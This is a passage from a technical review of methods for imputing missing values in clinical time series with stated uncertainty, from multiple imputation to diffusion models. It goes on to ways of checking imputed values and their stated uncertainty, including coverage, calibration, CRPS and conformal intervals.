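Q̄ = (1/*m*) Σ Qᵢ

Ū = (1/*m*) Σ Uᵢ

B = (1/(*m* − 1)) Σ (Qᵢ − Q̄)²

T = Ū + B + B/*m*

Ū is the within-imputation variance, the sampling error that would remain if the data were complete. B is the between-imputation variance, which comes from not knowing the missing values. The last term, B/*m*, accounts for averaging over a limited number of completed datasets.

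For example, an analyst might want to know how much higher mean lactate is in patients who died than in survivors. Three completed datasets give differences of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 mmol/L, with variances of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Then Q̄ = 1.5, Ū = 0.04 and B = (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/2 = 0.09, so T = 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.16 and the standard error is 0.4. An analyst who filled in the missing values only once would report a standard error of about 0.2. Missing values often add less uncertainty than this. In a worked example in *Rubin's Rules*, an online statistics chapter, the within-imputation variance is 0.796 and the between-imputation variance is 0.040, so the pooled standard error of 0.921 is only 3% larger than it would be without the between-imputation terms.

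T describes an estimate from the whole dataset. The distribution for one patient's missing lactate is the set of *m* draws, and three or five draws are too few to estimate a 95% interval.

### Why the coefficients must vary too

An online textbook chapter, *How to generate multiple imputations*, explains the options using one English house's weekly gas consumption and the outdoor temperature. To fill in a deleted gas reading from a week at 5 °C, an analyst can use the regression line's prediction, add random noise to it, or add noise and also allow for uncertainty about the line. A companion page, *Imputation under the normal linear normal*, describes how to include uncertainty about the line by either drawing the coefficients from their posterior or refitting the regression to a bootstrap sample, made up of records picked at random from the original data with repeats allowed.

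Uncertainty about the line matters more for a group's average than for a single patient's value. In the earlier one-weight imputer, the weight had a posterior SD of 0.1 mmHg per beat, and individual pressures scattered with an SD of 6 mmHg. Suppose 100 patients with missing pressures all have heart rates ten beats above average. Drawing the weight at random adds a variance of only 1 to each patient's noise variance of 36. The noise differs from patient to patient, so it mostly cancels out in the group's average, where its SD is 6/√100 = 0.6 mmHg. An error in the weight shifts all 100 fills in the same direction, so it contributes its full SD of 1.0 mmHg. The average should therefore vary between completed datasets with an SD of √(0.36 + 1) ≈ 1.2 mmHg, and keeping the weight fixed would cut that by about half.

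Rubin called imputations "proper" if they lead to valid pooled estimates and variances. *Towards an MI-proper Predictive Mean Matching* examines predictive mean matching, a popular method that fills each gap with a measured value from a similar record. Existing versions are improper and underestimate the total variance, and the bias is large in small samples.

Proper imputation and methods that use a posterior over network weights both draw the model's parameters given the data, then draw the missing value given those parameters. *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (2011) describes multiple imputations as a possible by-product of Bayesian calculations. A regression has few enough coefficients for an exact posterior, so it avoids the approximation errors of Bayes by Backprop. But Bayesian draws don't guarantee valid pooled results. The statistician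 Nielsen showed that Bayesian multiple imputation is not proper in general, and argued that it is inefficient even when it is proper. Using a single regression also leaves out uncertainty about the regression's form, which *An Approach to Addressing Multiple Imputation Model Uncertainty Using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2019) tries to include by averaging over several imputation models.

Multiple imputation suits research on a whole dataset, but it is awkward to use for a single new patient. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the hospital adds the new patient to the development data, refits the imputation models, generates new completed datasets and refits the risk model to each one. This takes time and requires secure storage of the development data.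 Random imputation models must also include the outcome to avoid bias, and because a new patient's outcome is not yet known, the procedure has to impute it too.

For risk models in clinical use, Mi and colleagues suggest filling in missing values with a fixed regression that leaves out the outcome and always gives the same value for the same record. They cite simulations in which models predicted about as well with this method as with multiple imputation, but it doesn't provide a distribution for an individual patient's missing value. A developer who needs a distribution could save several sets of coefficients, drawn from regressions without the outcome, and apply each set to the new patient's record.

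### Dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout obtains random draws from an ordinary network trained with dropout, which switches off some units at random during training. Developers normally turn all the units back on when they use the network, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off. The imputer fills the same record perhaps 50 times, each time with a different random set of units off, and the developer uses the spread of the fills as an estimate of the spread across posterior draws. The method requires no extra training, so it is a natural choice for a developer who already has such a network.

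The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. Suppose an imputer estimates blood pressure as 80 mmHg plus contributions of −8, −6, +4 and −3 from its last four units, which gives 67. Dropout switches off each unit with probability *p* and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − *p*), which keeps the average estimate at 67. The variance of the estimate is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (8² + 6² + 4² + 3²) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × 125

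With the same network weights, the SD is 3.7 mmHg at *p* = 0.1 and 11.2 mmHg at *p* = 0.5. If training on ten times as many patients left the four contributions unchanged, the spread would also stay the same, whereas an exact posterior would narrow. Developers can tune *p* on held-out data, but they are then partly choosing the spread themselves. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) add in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* that dropout tends to make aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty harder to distinguish.

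A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random starting weights. To fill a gap, the imputer runs all of them and compares their estimates, which tend to differ most for unusual patients. Gupta and colleagues describe ensembles as typically better calibrated than other approaches but say they take a lot of computation to train. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, but imputing values for each patient then takes only five passes, which can run in parallel. When Hossain and Milani repeated imputers with different random seeds on tabular data, the benefit to calibration levelled off at about five runs.

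The members of an ensemble may disagree in ways that a factorised posterior does not capture, as the retrained networks in Kulkarni and Chandra's sleep study suggest. An ensemble is therefore a sensible first test of whether a Bayesian imputer's spread is too narrow, if the developer has the compute to train one.

A dropout network or an ensemble, like a Bayesian imputer, needs a noise output to give a full predictive distribution. The members of an ensemble can also all impute similar wrong values if they share a restriction, such as GRU-D's decay formula.

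### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats a patient's whole lactate curve as random. It starts from a distribution over possible curves, in which a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at any two times are correlated. It then updates this distribution with the patient's measurements. If *y* contains the measured values as deviations from the average, the missing value has

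mean = rᵀR⁻¹*y*

variance = σ²(1 + η − rᵀR⁻¹r)

R contains the correlations between the measured times, with the noise term η added to its diagonal, and r contains their correlations with the missing time. σ² is the curve's variance before any measurements. With one measurement and no noise, the mean is *ky* and the variance is σ²(1 − *k*²), where *k* is the correlation between the two times.

Suppose a patient's last lactate was 4.0 mmol/L, the average is 2.0, σ is 1.5, and the correlation after *d* hours is exp(−*d*²/50):

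| Hours since the test | Correlation | Estimated lactate | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

As in GRU-D, the estimate drifts towards the average, but here the SD grows at the same time. Once the kernel is fixed, the SD depends on when the measurements were taken but not on their values, so a patient whose lactate has just doubled gets the same SD as a stable patient tested at the same hours.

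The calculation inverts R, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. This is manageable for 48 hourly values of one variable, but 35 variables over 48 hours could give 1,680 values, and the inversion would take about 43,000 times as long. Using a separate process for each variable avoids the large inversion but does not model the relationships between variables. Gaussian processes suit small datasets and smooth signals, and can work from a single patient's measurements.

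*Integrative analysis and imputation of multiple data streams via deep Gaussian processes* links the variables by stacking Gaussian processes in two layers. In the first layer, three processes estimate how carbon dioxide, the difference between sodium and chloride, and lactate change over time. These quantities help determine blood acidity, so the second layer uses them to predict pH. A measured pH can therefore narrow the range for a missing lactate. The algorithm repeatedly draws the missing values that pass from the first layer to the second, calculates a mean and variance for each draw, and combines them using the law of total variance.

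The researchers tested the method on 14 admission windows from a paediatric intensive care unit, each with 19 to 115 hourly time points, and hid 10% to 40% of the values at random. The deep process had the lowest errors with 10% or 20% hidden, matched separate Gaussian processes at 30%, and had slightly higher errors at 40%. Its distributions fitted the hidden values about as well as the separate processes' did at 10% and 20%, and better at 30% and 40%. In one example, the interval for a hidden lactate value was narrower when the other two quantities remained visible.

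The test favoured the deep process in one respect, because the imputer could see every pH value and the hospital had measured all three quantities at the same time as pH. In a real gap, nobody has taken the blood sample, so the pH would usually be missing too. The deep process and the separate processes also beat MICE, but the researchers gave MICE only time and pH as inputs. They recommend starting with an ordinary Gaussian process and adding layers only if validation shows a need, since the deep version needs a lot of computation on larger datasets.

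### GP-VAE: drawing the patient's hidden state

Latent-variable models assume that a few hidden numbers, which might represent the patient's physiological state, produce all the measurements in an hour. *GP-VAE* (Fortuin, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2019) combined this idea with a Gaussian process. A neural network called the encoder takes the incomplete record, with zeros in the gaps, and outputs a distribution over the hidden state's path through the stay. The imputer draws a path from this distribution, and a second network, the decoder, converts the hidden state at each hour into estimates of all 35 variables. Drawing more paths gives more completed records.

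The Gaussian process keeps the hidden path smooth. Its kernel, 1/(1 + *d*²/ℓ²), decreases slowly as the time gap *d* grows, so the model can follow both fast and slow changes. With the time scale ℓ set to 5 hours, the correlation after 20 hours is 0.06, compared with 0.0003 for the kernel in the lactate example. Fortuin and colleagues also restricted the form of the encoder's distribution so that the computation needed for a draw grows in proportion to the number of hours instead of its cube.

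GP-VAE treats the hidden state as random but keeps the weights of its encoder and decoder fixed. The spread of its imputed values therefore reflects the range of hidden states that could explain the patient's measurements if the decoder is right, but not the possibility that a different decoder would have fitted the training data equally well.

On PhysioNet 2012, Fortuin and colleagues tested how well a simple regression could predict death from the imputed values. The AUROC was 0.730 for GP-VAE, 0.742 for BRITS and 0.710 for carrying the last value forward. They present GP-VAE's distributions as its advantage over BRITS, but their evidence on clinical data is a plot for one patient, with wider intervals for sparse and noisy variables. GP-VAE is most useful for producing many smooth, complete versions of a record when accuracy matters less.

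### V-RIN: using the variance in the prediction

Most imputers leave the use of their uncertainty to someone else. Mulyadi, Jun and Suk (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational-Recurrent Imputation Network for Clinical Time Series*, built an imputer, V-RIN, that feeds its own uncertainty into a prediction of death. An autoencoder first gives each missing value a mean and an SD, *u*, with *u* set to zero for measured values. The network then computes a weight

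*v* = exp(−max(0, W*u* + *b*))

where W and *b* are learned. This is GRU-D's decay formula with uncertainty in place of time. V-RIN estimates each variable from the others in the same hour and multiplies the result by *v*. It then merges this with an estimate from the patient's history, puts the merged value in the gap and passes the record to a recurrent network that predicts death.

For example, with W = 1 and *b* = 0, an SD of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.82 and an SD of 1.5 gives 0.22. If the values are standardised, a same-hour estimate of 2.0 becomes 1.64 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. The weighting moves uncertain estimates towards zero, which is the average. However, the prediction network receives the shrunken value and the mask but not *v*. An estimate of 0.55 with an SD of 0.2 would also become 0.45, so the network may not be able to distinguish a patient who is probably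 near average from one who may be very ill.

Mulyadi and colleagues trained V-RIN with and without the weighting. These are the AUROCs for predicting death after they removed 10% of the measured values:

| Dataset | Direction | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012 | Forward only | 0.8311 | 0.8347 |
| PhysioNet 2012 | Both directions | 0.8393 | 0.8401 |
| MIMIC-III | Forward only | 0.8634 | 0.8650 |
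| MIMIC-III | Both directions | 0.8695 | 0.8691 |

They repeated the experiment with 5% removed. Across all eight comparisons, the weighting raised the AUROC six times and lowered it twice, and the largest gain was 0.0056. The standard deviation across the five test folds was 0.007 to 0.018. Mulyadi and colleagues call the improvement significant, but even if real, it is small. Replacing an ordinary recurrent network with their recurrent imputation network, which adds time decay, raised the AUROC on PhysioNet 2012 much more, from 0.8098 to 0.8311.

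*Uncertainty-Gated Stochastic Sequential Model for EHR Mortality Prediction* (Jun, Mulyadi and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, applies a similar idea inside the recurrent network. The variance of the filled values controls how strongly they change the hidden state. This variance correlated closely with the size of the model's errors, so it is useful for ranking the filled values by likely error. Both models need only one pass, which makes them candidates for live use, but their networks have fixed weights and their variance is mainly aleatoric.

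### CSDI: turning noise into possible records

Tashiro, Song and colleagues (2021), in *CSDI*, adapted diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, to fill gaps. During training, they hide a random share of the measured values and mix each hidden value *x* with noise ε:

noisy value = √α × *x* + √(1 − α) × ε

The network learns to estimate the noise ε from the noisy values and the measurements that remain visible. With α = 0.25, a standardised lactate of 1.2 and noise of −0.4 give a noisy value of 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.87 × 0.4 ≈ 0.25, and the network should estimate ε as −0.4. Training covers 50 noise levels, from almost none to almost pure noise.

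To fill a patient's record, CSDI runs the process in reverse:

1. Put a random number in every gap.
2. Estimate how much of each number is noise, using the patient's measurements.
3. Remove part of that noise and add a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all 50 steps are complete, and save the filled record.
5. Start again from new random numbers to obtain another record.

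Tashiro and colleagues use CSDI to generate 100 records per patient. The main advantage is that the distribution can have any shape. For each of the 100 patients whose lactate was either 1.5 or 6.0, a well-trained CSDI would generate about 80 samples near 1.5 and 20 near 6.0.

Tashiro and colleagues hid 10% of the measured values in PhysioNet 2012 at random, and the median of CSDI's samples had a mean absolute error of 0.217, compared with 0.284 for BRITS. When they hid 90%, the gap narrowed, with errors of 0.481 for CSDI and 0.517 for BRITS. They also scored the full distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which is lower for distributions that are narrow and close to the true value. CSDI scored 0.238, a Gaussian process that links the variables 0.489, GP-VAE 0.574 and V-RIN 0.808.

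V-RIN came last on this score even though its point estimates (0.271) were more accurate than those of BRITS. This is probably because its variance comes from the autoencoder, while its final estimate also uses the patient's history. A variance that helps a prediction network may therefore not be a usable error bar.

CSDI's samples express mainly aleatoric uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues use the law of total variance to split the variance of a single denoising step into two parts, one from fresh noise and one from disagreement between networks with different weights. CSDI uses one fixed set of weights, so the second part is zero at every step. All 100 samples come from the same learned distribution, and drawing 10,000 would only estimate that distribution more precisely. The distribution may be wide for some kinds of patient because the network had too few examples of them, so a little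 model uncertainty can enter indirectly. But nothing in the method makes the distribution widen for a patient unlike anyone in the training data.

Varying the network's weights as well adds epistemic uncertainty to the distribution. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (2024) uses a second network to generate many sets of weights and draws many samples with each, which separates the two kinds of uncertainty. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) also estimates epistemic uncertainty from a posterior over the weights. Computation grows in proportion to the number of sets of weights. CSDI's 100 samples of 50 steps each already take 5,000 network evaluations per patient, and five sets of weights would take 25,000.

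Gupta and colleagues avoid the extra samples by calculating how sensitive each denoising step is to a random subset of the weights. In a toy example with nine clusters of data, their method gave high uncertainty to samples that fell between clusters, while two existing methods treated many of them as reliable. They tested it on synthetic time series but have not yet shown that it works on patient records.

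Tashiro and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from CSDI is slow. It suits filling gaps in stored records, especially when a missing value could lie in two separate ranges. For live use, a developer would have to train it on records that end at the present hour, as with BRITS.

### Choosing a method for one new patient

The table compares these methods with the Bayesian imputers from the earlier sections when each imputer uses only measurements up to the present hour. None of the methods, as described here, corrects for tests that clinicians skipped for reasons the record doesn't include.

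| Method | Uncertainty captured | Computation per patient | Suitability for one new patient in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple imputation | Noise and regression coefficients | Refitting for each of *m* datasets, or *m* sets of saved regressions | Poor in the standard form, better with saved coefficients |
| Bayesian weights | Epistemic, plus aleatoric with a noise output | About 50 passes | Good if the passes are fast |
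| Monte Carlo dropout | Approximately epistemic, plus aleatoric with a noise output | About 50 passes | Good if the passes are fast |
| Deep ensemble | Epistemic, plus aleatoric with a noise output | One pass through each of about five networks | Good, after costly training |
| Gaussian process | The patient's curve and measurement noise, usually with a fixed kernel | One matrix calculation | Good for a few variables |
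| GP-VAE | The patient's hidden state and noise, with fixed weights | One encoder pass, then one decoder pass per sample | Good, once retrained on past data only |
| V-RIN | Mainly aleatoric | One pass | Good in the forward-only version, but the variance is a poor error bar |
| CSDI | Mainly aleatoric, with any shape of distribution | 50 steps for each of 100 samples | Poor unless sampling becomes faster |

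## How to check filled values and their stated uncertainty

Researchers test an imputer's filled values and stated uncertainty by hiding some measured values and comparing the imputer's output with them, so the results depend on which values they hide.

### Hiding values the way hospitals lose them

Most studies hide values at random, as *Unveiling the Secrets* (2024) notes. This can make imputation far too easy. A blood-pressure cuff measures systolic and diastolic pressure together, and the two were always missing at the same times in all three hospital datasets that Giesa and colleagues used. Random hiding often removes only one, so an imputer can estimate it from the other.

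To create realistic gaps, Giesa and colleagues recorded which of five vital signs were missing at each time step and counted how often one combination followed another. They used these counts to build a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one, and used it to generate gaps in stretches of real records that had no missing values. In MIMIC-III, the normalised error for systolic pressure was 0.6% with random gaps and 9.9% with realistic ones. With random gaps, a bidirectional neural imputer had about half the mean absolute error of linear interpolation (1.2% against 2.1%), but with realistic gaps, interpolation had a slightly lower error.

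The approach needs complete records, which limits the patients it can include. Only 14,286 of the 34,472 MIMIC-III patients had a usable stretch of data, and the average record length fell from 57 hours to 21.

Other researchers place gaps where the patient's condition would cause them. Toye, Celik and Kleinberg (2025), in *Benchmarking Missing Data Imputation Methods for Time Series Using Real-World Test Cases*, tested 12 imputers on glucose and heart-rate data. The imputers were significantly more accurate when values were missing completely at random (MCAR) than when they were missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). Huang and colleagues used linear interpolation to fill gaps in arterial pressure data from MIMIC-III. The root mean squared error (RMSE) was 4.4 mmHg when gaps were scattered at random, 9.2 mmHg when another vital sign triggered them, and 11.9 mmHg when extreme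 pressures did. The triggered gaps were also longer, so the increase in error reflects both their placement and their length.

### Four vital signs in 26,167 stays

Poette and colleagues based their tests on the gaps they had found in MIMIC-IV. They hid values in three ways: at random, in blocks of one to three hours that removed all four vital signs, as when a patient leaves for a scan, and in four-hour blocks that removed one sign, as when a sensor fails. They trained the neural imputers only on random gaps, so the blocks also tested how well each imputer performed on an unfamiliar pattern.

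The table shows some of the methods' mean absolute error (MAE) in standard deviations. US-GAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces filled values and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

| Hidden values | SAITS | US-GAN | Linear interpolation | Last value carried forward | BRITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.430 | 0.433 | 0.445 | 0.520 | 0.609 |
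| All signs, 1 hour | 0.435 | 0.433 | 0.438 | 0.513 | 0.666 |
| All signs, 2 hours | 0.462 | 0.483 | 0.475 | 0.561 | 0.678 |
| All signs, 3 hours | 0.450 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.541 | 0.673 |
| Blood pressure only, 4 hours | 0.478 | 0.502 | 0.541 | 0.642 | 0.739 |
| Heart rate only, 4 hours | 0.297 | 0.413 | 0.306 | 0.392 | 0.388 |

SAITS had the lowest error in six of the eight tests and US-GAN in the other two, but linear interpolation was nearly as accurate. For mean blood pressure, SAITS was more accurate than interpolation by 0.5 to 0.9 mmHg on average, depending on the type of gap. Poette and colleagues attribute the small difference to weak correlations among the four signs and strong correlations between each sign and its own recent values, which are all that interpolation uses. SAITS had its largest advantage on blood pressure when only the blood pressure sensor failed and the other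 three signs remained available.

The article's own results don't support its claim that error rose steadily with the length of the gap and that each extra hour produced a disproportionate rise. Interpolation's MAE rose from 0.438 at one hour to 0.475 at two, then fell to 0.460 at three, and SAITS followed the same pattern. These changes are much larger than the variation of about 0.001 to 0.002 between repeated runs. For blood pressure alone, interpolation error did rise with each hour, from 7.17 to 7.47 to 7.69 mmHg, but the third hour added less than the second. The RMSE also rose with each hour, so large errors may have become more common in longer gaps even though the average error did not rise steadily.

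Poette and colleagues also conclude that random gaps give over-optimistic results, but their figures show a much smaller effect than those of Giesa and colleagues. Interpolation did slightly better on one-hour blocks than on random gaps. One reason for the smaller effect may be that none of their four signs is a near-duplicate of another, so the values left visible reveal less about the hidden ones. Another may be that hiding 30% of values at random leaves about half of the hidden hours with at least one missing neighbour, so many of the random gaps last longer than an hour.

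Errors were largest at the lowest and highest pressures. When the true mean pressure was below 65 mmHg, the RMSE was 15.2 mmHg for SAITS and 16.5 mmHg for linear interpolation, compared with about 9 to 11 mmHg over all pressures. Above 100 mmHg, the RMSE was 16.7 mmHg for SAITS and 17.3 mmHg for linear interpolation. With an error of 15 mmHg, a dangerous pressure of 58 mmHg could be filled in as an acceptable 73 mmHg.

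The exact figures for low pressures need some caution. According to the article, only 1.4% of the hidden values were below 65 mmHg. But a quarter of all pressures in the dataset were 68 mmHg or lower, and a normal distribution with the dataset's mean and SD would put about 18% below 65. The group may therefore not match its label exactly. Some increase in error at the extremes is also unavoidable, because imputers pull unusual values towards ordinary ones.

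### What an average error leaves out

*The Stationarity Bias*, a 2026 study of glucose data, argues that the average error mostly reflects calm periods and hides failures during critical ones. Suppose 95 of 100 hidden values come from calm hours and five from critical hours. An imputer with an average error of 3 mmHg in the calm hours and 20 in the critical hours has an overall MAE of 3.85. Another with errors of 2.5 and 28 has an MAE of 3.78, so it looks better even though it does much worse when the patient is in danger. *The Stationarity Bias* recommends reporting results separately for calm and critical periods.

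Point errors also favour imputers that ignore uncertainty. Yang, Suen and Chen (2025), in *Masking criteria for selecting an imputation model*, prove that an imputer that gives one fixed value for each gap always gets the best score in a hide-and-compare test. If a missing pressure has a variance of 36 around its conditional mean, filling in the mean gives an average squared error of 36. A random draw from the correct distribution gives twice that, 72, because the draw and the true value each have a variance of 36.

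*How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) notes that choosing an imputation method by RMSE can also bias later analyses, because RMSE favours filled values that artificially strengthen the relationships between variables.

### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. The table gives an invented example in which a researcher has hidden ten blood pressures. Each 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations (SDs), and the last column gives the size of the error in SDs.

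| Patient | Estimate | SD | 90% interval | True value | Error in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 6 | 72–92 | 85 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 76 | 5 | 68–84 | 75 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 90 | 8 | 77–103 | 84 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 71 | 5 | 63–79 | 73 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 79 | 6 | 69–89 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 85 | 5 | 77–93 | 83 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 74 | 5 | 66–82 | 70 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 88 | 10 | 72–104 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 70 | 5 | 62–78 | 58 | 2.4 |
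| 10 | 68 | 5 | 60–76 | 55 | 2.6 |

Eight of the ten intervals contain the true value, so the coverage is 80% instead of the stated 90%. The intervals are 19.7 mmHg wide on average. Width matters because an imputer could reach full coverage by giving every patient an interval from 0 to 200 mmHg. Among imputers with the right coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most useful.

Ten values are too few to prove that the intervals are too narrow. Even if the true coverage were 90%, two or more of the ten values would fall outside their intervals about 26% of the time. With 1,000 independent values, the standard error of the coverage would be about one percentage point. Hidden values from the same patient tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 values from 20 patients give a much less precise estimate of coverage than 1,000 values from 1,000 patients.

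A calibration curve repeats the calculation at other levels. A 50% interval extends 0.67 SDs on either side of the estimate and contains four of the ten values. An 80% interval extends 1.28 SDs and contains eight. The curve plots the observed coverage (40%, 80% and 80%) against the stated levels (50%, 80% and 90%). A perfectly calibrated imputer's curve would follow the diagonal.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the curve as its average distance from the diagonal:

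ECE = (1/|Q|) Σ |Cov(q) − q|

Q is the set of stated levels, |Q| is the number of levels, and Cov(q) is the observed coverage at level q. For the three levels above, the ECE is (10 + 0 + 10)/3 = 6.7 percentage points.

### Good coverage overall, poor coverage for the sickest

The two values in the table that fall outside their intervals belong to the patients with the lowest pressures. A larger test can have the same problem even when its overall coverage is correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are stable and 100 are in shock. If the 90% intervals contain the true value for 846 of the stable patients (94%) and 54 of those in shock (54%), the overall coverage is exactly 90%. The ECE would not show the failure either, because it also averages over all patients.

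Researchers therefore need to measure coverage in separate groups, and how they define the groups matters. If an imputer's only information about a patient is that pressures in the population have a mean of 78 mmHg and an SD of 14.5 mmHg, its correct 90% interval is 54 to 102 mmHg. Among patients whose true pressure is below 54 mmHg, coverage is zero, even though the interval accurately reflects the available information. Grouping by the true value will make any imputer look overconfident at the extremes.

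A fairer test groups patients by information that was available before the gap was filled, such as the last lactate, a diagnosis of shock, treatment with drugs that raise blood pressure or the length of the gap. If the intervals contain only 54% of the true values for patients with a known diagnosis of shock, the imputer has failed to use that diagnosis properly. Grouping results by the true value is still useful to clinicians because it shows how often the imputer would miss a dangerous blood pressure.

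### Scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines accuracy and calibration in one number. If x is the true value, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the imputer's distribution, then

CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term of the CRPS is the average distance from the draws to the true value. The second term lowers the score when the draws are spread out, but if an imputer spreads them too widely, the first term raises the score by more than the second lowers it. For a point estimate, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

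The earlier group of 100 patients, 80 with a lactate of 1.5 and 20 with 6.0, shows the difference from an ordinary error measure. One imputer always fills in 1.5, while another gives the correct distribution, an 80% chance of 1.5 and a 20% chance of 6.0.

| | Always 1.5 | Correct distribution |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS when the true value is 1.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| CRPS when the true value is 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.88 |
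| Average CRPS | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| MAE of a single fill | 0.90 | 1.44 |

The correct distribution has a better CRPS but a worse MAE. Yang and colleagues prove that scoring hidden values in this way selects imputers with the right distribution for each value.

A researcher can also use ranks to test an imputer's stated uncertainty. The researcher hides one known value per patient, draws many replacements from the imputer and finds where the true value ranks among them. With nine draws there are ten possible positions, and if the distribution is right, each should occur in about a tenth of patients. If the true value lies above all nine draws in 30% of patients, the imputer draws high values too rarely. Too many true values at both ends would mean the draws are spread too narrowly.

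Neither test checks whether the filled values in one record are consistent with each other. If the errors in five missing hours are independent, the 90% intervals for those hours all contain the true values only 59% of the time. Errors in neighbouring hours are usually correlated, which makes the figure higher. Judging whether a patient's pressure stayed above 65 throughout a gap requires a test of the whole sequence of filled values.

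A good CRPS doesn't guarantee good coverage. *GAUDI* (2026) compared diffusion imputers on air-quality time series. An adapted version of CSDI had the best CRPS, but its 90% intervals contained only 63% of the hidden values, and those of GAUDI's own model contained 53%. Part of the shortfall arises because each interval came from only 20 samples. With that many samples and a common way of estimating percentiles, even a perfectly calibrated model would reach only about 81%. The remaining shortfall is still large, so an imputer's ability to generate random samples isn't evidence that their spread is right.

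### Accuracy and calibration in six imputers

Hossain and Milani made the broadest comparison of accuracy and calibration. They took five complete datasets, hid values under all three missingness mechanisms and tested six imputers. Three of these show the main result: MICE, SoftImpute (which fills a table by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of it) and MIWAE (a neural network that draws missing values from a few hidden variables). These are the MAEs, in standard deviations, with 30% of values missing completely at random:

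| Dataset | MICE | SoftImpute | MIWAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.784 | 0.603 | 0.567 |
| Energy | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.431 |
| Housing | 0.779 | 0.472 | 0.406 |
| Biodegradation | 0.331 | 0.425 | 0.515 |
| Cancer | 0.911 | 0.607 | 0.497 |

MICE was the least accurate of the three on four of the five datasets, yet it had the best calibration of all six imputers. SoftImpute was more accurate on those four but had the worst calibration, with intervals that were too narrow. MIWAE combined good accuracy with reasonable calibration but took much more computation. GAIN, a generative adversarial network, produced intervals that were too wide.

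SoftImpute's poor calibration is partly a consequence of its design. It fills in almost the same values on every run, and Hossain and Milani had to use the tiny differences between runs as its uncertainty, so its intervals were bound to be too narrow. The result therefore doesn't show that accurate imputers are badly calibrated in general.

Accuracy and calibration usually worsened from data missing completely at random (MCAR) to missing at random (MAR) to missing not at random (MNAR). On the biodegradation data, the error of MICE rose from 0.331 under MCAR to 0.341 under MAR and 0.524 under MNAR. On the housing data, however, the imputers did better under MAR than under MCAR because some of the variables are closely related.

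All five datasets were tables of unrelated records, with no time order and no gaps lasting for hours, so the ranking may not hold for clinical time series. Poette and colleagues tested random gaps in vital signs and found an MAE of 0.78 for MICE and 0.43 for SAITS, but they did not measure calibration.

### Recalibration

A developer can correct a badly calibrated imputer without retraining it. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) describes a method that compares each stated probability with the observed frequency on held-out data. If only 80 of 100 true values fall below the imputer's 95% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as 80%. It does the same at every level and fits a non-decreasing curve to the results. To get a corrected 95% quantile, the developer uses the curve to find the imputer's quantile that 95% of the held-out values fell below.

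This correction depends only on the stated probability, so it is the same for all patients. In the example with 94% coverage for stable patients and 54% for those in shock, the overall coverage is already right, so recalibration would leave the intervals unchanged. Fitting a separate curve for patients in shock would help if there were enough such patients.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction also uses held-out values to adjust the intervals, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee. A simple version for filled values works like this:

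1. Hide one measured value from each of n patients whose records the imputer did not train on.
2. Divide the absolute error of each fill by its stated SD to get a score.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, take the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it k.
4. For a new gap, use the estimate plus or minus k SDs.

For the ten blood pressures in the table, 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so k is the tenth and largest score, 2.6. A filled value with an SD of 5 then has an interval of ±13 mmHg instead of ±8.2 mmHg.

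The guarantee requires only that the new value and the other ten be exchangeable, meaning that the 11 values could swap places without changing the probabilities. The new value's score is then equally likely to take any of the 11 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it is larger than all the others is at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. This holds even if the distribution isn't Gaussian or the posterior over the weights is inaccurate.

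Conformal methods can be added to any of the imputers described earlier. *CoCAI* (2025) notes that percentiles of CSDI's samples do not guarantee coverage. It adds a conformal margin at each time step so that the intervals contain the whole path with the chosen probability.

The guarantee does not limit the width of the intervals, which can be very wide if the model is poor. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) predicts how long patients stay in hospital. Its Bayesian intervals were 0.75 days wide and contained only 14.1% of the true values, while a conformal version contained 94.3% with intervals about 16 days wide. The study presents the 14.1% as a result after recalibration, but it probably describes the original intervals, because the average SD before recalibration was 0.19 days, which would give a 95% interval 0.75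 days wide (2 × 1.96 × 0.19). The 14.1% is therefore weak evidence against recalibration.

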